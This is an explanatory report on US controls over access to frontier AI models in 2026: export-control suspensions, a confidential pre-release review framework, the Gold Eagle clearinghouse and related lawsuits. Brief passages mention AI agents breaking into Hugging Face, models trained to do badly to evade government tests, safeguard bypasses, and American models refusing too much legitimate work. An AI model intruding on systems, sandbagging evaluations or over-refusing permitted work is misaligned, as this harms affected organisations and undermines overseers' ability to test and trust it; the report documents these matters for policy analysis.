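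OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each of them. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman later wrote publicly that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

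The restriction went further than OpenAI's safety framework required. The company had judged that GPT-5.6 did not reach the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. It had expected to release the model in stages, but not to a group this small. It accepted the limits temporarily but said they should not become standard practice, because they kept the best tools from users, security teams and partners abroad.

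Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That accurately describes the executive order, but OpenAI received the request while a competitor's best models were offline on Commerce's instructions, so it had good reason to think that refusing could harm the company.

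### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Whether it had the power to do so depends on what a user of the model receives.

Commerce can impose a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, and had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The rule it cited this time concerns military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review found this odd, and noted that Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The department also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

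The export rules also had to cover what the letter restricted. Besides shipments abroad, those rules cover "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the United States. Suppose a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle asks Fable to correct a spreadsheet formula. Anthropic's servers run the model and send her the corrected formula, but the model's weights never leave the servers. This would be a deemed export only if Anthropic released its technology to her by answering.

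The department's past statements suggest that it had not. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. The programmer in Seattle does not see how Fable works. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered them.

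Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so access can reveal something valuable about a model. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as one because distillation is possible.

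Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument, that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. This theory would cover dangerous answers but not the corrected spreadsheet formula. To justify stopping every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not prevent dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models themselves, not their answers, as the controlled items.

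The government's case is strongest for the weights, because giving a foreign employee a copy of them looks much more like a release of technology. But a rule limited to the weights would not have affected Fable's customers, and it would have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

The order also faces a free-speech objection related to the one Daniel Bernstein raised about encryption code. Legion, which sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions, but that protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used. Fable's customers would also have to rely mainly on a right to receive information, because they had lost a service, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his own work.

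If a prompt and its answer are an export, every American company that runs a model online needs to know each user's nationality whenever the government places that model under export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they now had to consider whether they needed such checks. Users would lose more privacy. A later order might also meet less resistance, because a company that could sort its users by nationality would cut off only foreigners, and Americans would have less reason to complain.

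### What the critics asked for

The largest public response came from people who work in computer security. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026) reported more than 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June, and *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) reported more than 125 by 16 June. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

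The signatories argued that the order took the best tools from people who repair software, while attackers could get similar results from other models, including Chinese ones. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* reports that they also wanted officials to consult industry and academics, make rules democratically, enforce them openly with time to fix faults, and restrict models no more than safety requires. Many signatories worked for companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, so the letter was only partly public-interest input.

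AI Village, which organises public tests of AI systems at the DEF CON hacker conference, helped draft the letter. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, the group accepted that governments may regulate AI companies. But it said that determined attackers can bypass any language model's safeguards, so no frontier model could stay on the market if one successful bypass justified a suspension. It also pointed out that Americans depend on the work of many open-source developers who are not American.

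EFF called for "rational and evenhanded" rules. It considered export controls especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards, but it accepted that the cybersecurity risks were real and might eventually justify limited regulation. It also complained that Commerce had singled out Anthropic while similar models faced only voluntary testing. The GPT-5.6 preview later weakened that complaint, although OpenAI had received a request before launch rather than a legal order after it, as Anthropic had. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had welcomed the order against Anthropic as proof that he was right to remove the company from the Pentagon, which made the order look more like part of their earlier dispute.

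The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, focused on the lists of approved customers. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. He told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the rights to receive information and to speak anonymously. Publishing the criteria would have addressed his first complaint, but a nationality check would still conflict with anonymity.

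In Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. They set these out in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They wanted to know:

- whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard
- whether it had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the fault
- who would decide to restore access, and on what criteria
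- whether any general control on AI models would go through notice and comment

They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the emerging-technology statute it relied on. They did not ask Lutnick to lift the order, but they requested answers by 26 June. He allowed Mythos 5 to return to approved organisations that same day.

Legion was the only one of these critics that could have forced the government to act. Its software developers included Canadians working from Canada, so the order affected the company directly, and it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It said the harm to its business was "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, and no court decided whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning,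 evidence or process. A lawyer at the firm Spencer Fane called that the real question, according to the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Groups that favoured government testing were also unhappy. ARI had asked Trump for screening a month earlier, but MacKenzie, speaking for ARI in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*, said that regulating AI consistently was imperative. Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but objected that this order did not follow such a process.

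### What ended the suspension

Lutnick's letters support negotiation as the main explanation. On 26 June he cited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government on the risks, and on 30 June he tied the end of the controls to what the company had agreed to do. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. These concessions were substantial, given that the company had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

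As part of the same bargain, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the filter improved security only modestly, though it gave officials a specific change to cite when they reversed their decision. The filter also made Fable somewhat less useful, because it more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model.

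Commercial and foreign-policy worries probably made both sides more willing to settle. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors would worry if the government could switch off the company's products. For the administration, a long suspension could have shaken confidence in American AI and given Chinese developers time to catch up. Some European lawmakers were already calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that this explanation comes from commentators, not officials.

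The government may have lifted the controls partly because it had gained the time it wanted to strengthen its systems. Early on, the official had expected that work to take a few weeks, and the suspension lasted less than three. No published record confirms this explanation.

There is less evidence that public pressure ended the suspension. Commerce lifted the order after the security professionals asked it to, and people could use the models again. But nothing published connects the decision to their letter, the House members' questions or Legion's lawsuit, and Anthropic was making the same request in meetings with officials throughout June. The critics may have made a long suspension politically harder to sustain. Even if they did help end it, the public only regained the access it had on 11 June.

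Their requests about procedure did not succeed. The reported conditions applied only to Anthropic and did not require Commerce to publish its criteria, share its evidence or give a company time to fix a fault before suspending a model. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

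## The unpublished US review framework, July–December 2026

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the White House had not yet written the rules for the voluntary preview that President Trump had ordered in June. It finished them by 1 August and kept them confidential. Senators and non-profits then spent months trying to find out what the rules contained and which organisations the government was letting use new models before everyone else.

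### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The administration first carried out a different part of the June order, on software flaws. On 14 July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury leads with the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency. AI models had begun to find flaws faster than people could check and repair them.

According to National Law Review, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects reports of flaws found by AI tools, sorts out overlaps and ranks the reports by urgency. It passes some of them to VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University where coordinators and software makers arrange repairs. If models at three banks find the same flaw in a common database program, Gold Eagle should be able to send the volunteers who maintain it one report instead of the three they might otherwise get.

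VINCE has existed since 2020 and accepts some reports anonymously. The process for joining Gold Eagle was much less clear. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies with building the system but named none of them. When National Law Review wrote about the initiative, officials had published no guidance on how to take part or how they would protect the information companies submitted.

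As described, Gold Eagle distributes warnings and repairs, not access to models. A town's water utility, for example, could benefit from them without using the model that found the flaw.

### Government approval of early users

Later that week CNBC reported that the White House was now approving which organisations could use the strongest new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* noted. According to CNBC's source, as reported by Quartz (2026), Gold Eagle would make these decisions from then on.

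A White House official denied this, saying that the government did not approve releases, that companies dealt with it voluntarily, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC's source may have conflated two parts of the June order. One creates the clearinghouse for flaws, and the other lets officials and developers choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. National Law Review treated the two as separate.

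There is better evidence for the broader claim that officials were approving early users. In October the government had to list the records it was withholding from a non-profit, Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list includes 28 emails and letters that told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance to use a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) describes a memo of the same date from Sam Altman to OpenAI staff about government approval of GPT-5.6's first customers.

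The government also said that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. It therefore seems that companies proposed names and officials cleared them. The official's denial could still be literally true if companies were free to ignore a refusal, though few would have risked ignoring one so soon after the suspension of Anthropic's models.

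### What is known about the framework

On 3 August an official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials presented it to a group that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies.

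Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *White House Silent on Public Release of Its AI Framework* (2026), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the text the companies reviewed as a draft, although the official had called it complete. The government later dated its copy 31 July. If Semafor was right, the companies had less chance to change the framework than they had with the June order, which they saw before Trump signed it. But they had worked with officials on individual releases all summer and could have influenced the framework that way.

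Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios and other outlets.

| Subject | What leaked | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
| Open models | Left out, with no restriction on them after release | Whether a developer could volunteer one |
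| Review | Up to 30 days before release, by officials from several agencies | What standards a model has to meet |
| Security during the review | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on use by employees | How far a company's own staff could go on using the model |
| Trusted partners | They get the model before the public | Who they are, how officials choose them, and whether foreign governments qualify |

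Officials asked for models that were nearly ready for release, so the limit on employees would usually begin after most of the internal use had happened. The limit could have been important if it had begun earlier, because companies often use a model internally long before they release it. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

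Open-weight developers disagreed about whether their exclusion from the framework helped them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it spares them a review, but that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

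According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies must publish results or even confirm that they took part in a review. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model became public in September only because Altman mentioned it to Axios. He called the process "productive".

### The reasons for secrecy

People familiar with the August meeting told the Daily Signal that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still evolving. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House has also argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. One official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

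National security is a good reason to hide the tests themselves. A developer who knew them could train a model to do badly and avoid being covered, and a hostile government could learn which kinds of attack worried American officials. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal there was no good reason "to hide how the program works".

The argument that the framework is still evolving is weaker. Agencies often publish a text and then revise it, as NIST did with its guidance on misuse of AI models. Secrecy may also make a voluntary scheme less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

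### Requests to publish the rules

Senator Schiff and four other Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions on 3 August and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards and legal powers officials would use to restrict a model, which agencies would decide, and whether independent experts could help with the tests. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release.

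Two of the questions dealt directly with access. The senators asked what notice, evidence and appeal a company would get, and how the government would avoid cutting off American customers, allied users, infrastructure operators and foreign employees who posed no risk. They did not ask for those users to be able to appeal. A hospital that lost access to a model would have had to rely on the developer to contest the decision.

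The senators' main argument was about competition with China. They argued that if Washington might withdraw an American model without warning, customers would plan for that risk, and many would choose Chinese models that they could download and keep. As an example, they wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack on it because American models refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from safeguards, not from the framework, but the senators suspected that AI companies were overcorrecting because they did not know what the government wanted.

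The 30 days ran out in early September with the framework still unpublished. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), CDT and 26 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but wanted him to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets. They disagreed about what the framework should contain. ARI had asked Trump in May for mandatory testing, while Adam Thierer of R Street called the new scheme a "de facto licensing regime" drawn up in private. They could still ask for publication together, because each group needed to see the text before it could argue for a stronger or weaker one.

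They argued in their letter that secrecy favours the largest laboratories. A framework shown only to the biggest companies could shape the market, help those companies capture their regulator and entrench their models. A large developer that attended the briefing can plan a launch around a 30-day review and tell its customers what to expect, while a smaller rival has to guess. The argument has limits. Some smaller companies attended, and the leaked definition covers only the most advanced closed models, so a start-up far behind the leaders loses little by not knowing how the review works.

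The lack of a published framework especially affects companies that use the models, because a firm that is not on the list of trusted partners cannot find out what it would have to change to get on it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

The letter did not request a seat for civil society in the reviews or a way to contest exclusion from the list. Publishing the framework would have made both easier to request later.

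### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sent requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a separate request.

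According to its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies that took part, the terms on which they did so, and the criteria for granting or refusing access. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold for covering a model. It also asked for the same kind of information about Gold Eagle.

Protect Democracy asked the four agencies to speed up their handling of its records request. The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the science office said the group had to submit the request another way. The Treasury and the export bureau did not respond to the request for faster handling within the ten days the law allows. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September and asked the court to order them to release the records by the end of the month.

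To win faster treatment, it had to show that the information would lose its value if it came late. It gave three reasons:

- A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, so Congress needed to understand the programme before deciding whether to renew the law.
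- Developers released new models every few weeks or months, and officials could make new decisions about early access each time.
- OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis the same day. Outside experts were trying to prevent another such attack without knowing whether the government's review tested for the same behaviour.

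The second reason is probably the strongest because it does not depend on a single deadline or incident. If officials choose partners for a model in September and the records come out the following spring, everyone else may already have the model by then.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) added that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies for limiting the use of their technology. Judge Rita Lin had reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic, provisionally in March and in a final ruling on 27 August.

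In September the two sides reached an agreement, and on 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework, the terms of Gold Eagle that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the records on the legal authority for both programmes. The narrower request had no separate item for the selection criteria, so Protect Democracy would obtain them only if they appeared in one of those documents.

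The government responded on 30 October by withholding all the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite the September agreement. The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny examined the index and counted 30 records totaling 60 pages.

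| Records | Pages | Dates | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, the 2015 cyber law, privileged communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 cyber law, confidential business information |

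The government's claim of a national security exemption is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, and the official who spoke to Axios had treated the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or part of it may have been classified all along.

The other grounds for withholding the framework also look open to challenge. The 2015 law mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies and the government share, which does not obviously include rules that officials wrote for a review. The privilege for internal deliberation is meant for advice and drafts, and the White House had called this text complete. Hammond argued in August that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". The privilege for communications with the president, which the government can also invoke, may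 be harder to overcome.

The government has a better case for withholding the emails about partners. A developer's customer list can be valuable to competitors, and a list of companies with an advanced hacking tool could help someone steal the tool. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves named some members of their cybersecurity programmes. The government could also black out the names and release any explanation of how it had chosen the partners, but it maintained that it could not separate out anything for release.

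The only record the government cited on its legal authority is the draft executive order, dated nine days before Trump signed the final one. If the search was thorough, officials had no separate document explaining which statute allowed them to run the framework or Gold Eagle. The index also lists no record described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November. Protect Democracy had therefore obtained no records, but its lawsuit had forced the government to describe what it was withholding. Outsiders now know that the framework is seven pages long and that officials kept clearing partners until at least 17 September, after the two letters and the lawsuit.

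### The September accord and the federal testing centre

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

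Neither the leaked framework nor most company policies provide for an outside auditor to check whether a company does what it has promised. People outside the company benefit much less from an audit if they cannot read its findings. The announced deadlines concern the companies' internal safety work and do not change who may use their models.

Meanwhile, Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, stopped publishing its research, leaving the public with less information from the government's own testers. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety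 Are Reporting* (2026).

Some people told the news agency that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether that is happening.

### A lawsuit to stop more capable models

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued to halt the development of more capable AI models. Public Citizen had signed the September letter, which warned that the review gave the government power to restrict the public's access.

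A group can consistently want the government to explain who may use today's models and want companies to stop building stronger ones, but the two demands would affect access very differently. Publishing the framework could help a small security firm apply for the next model on the same terms as a bank, while a halt would mean that neither got it.

A halt would at least treat everyone alike, since no trusted partner would get a head start. It would also deny hospitals and researchers any benefits of a better model. Supporters think the danger outweighs that loss, and some people who build the models share their fears. CBS News reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, writing that people in the field believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on ways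 to control the pace of AI development, a milder request than a halt.

### Access at the end of 2026

Nothing published connects the letters or the lawsuits to a change in who could use a model. Anthropic widened access in the autumn by letting individual security researchers apply for Mythos, but it did so through its own programme and did not attribute the change to any of these requests. The framework itself affected access by formalising the early use by cleared partners that had begun in June.

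In November Trump replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Cairncross had carried out the June order, and his office had refused Protect Democracy's request. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, the Democrats who will take control of Congress in January have complained that the administration was at times too deferential to technology companies and was slow to explain a series of computer outages, which were caused by repairs to flaws that AI had found.

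The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would replace the confidential framework and put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, told Fortune that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her party would have to reintroduce the bill in January if it does not pass before then, and Trump could veto it.

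The new Democratic majority will chair the committees that issue subpoenas, so it can demand the framework sooner than it can replace it. Freedom of Information Act exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, but the White House could still claim executive privilege. A committee that obtained the seven pages would have to decide how much of them to publish.
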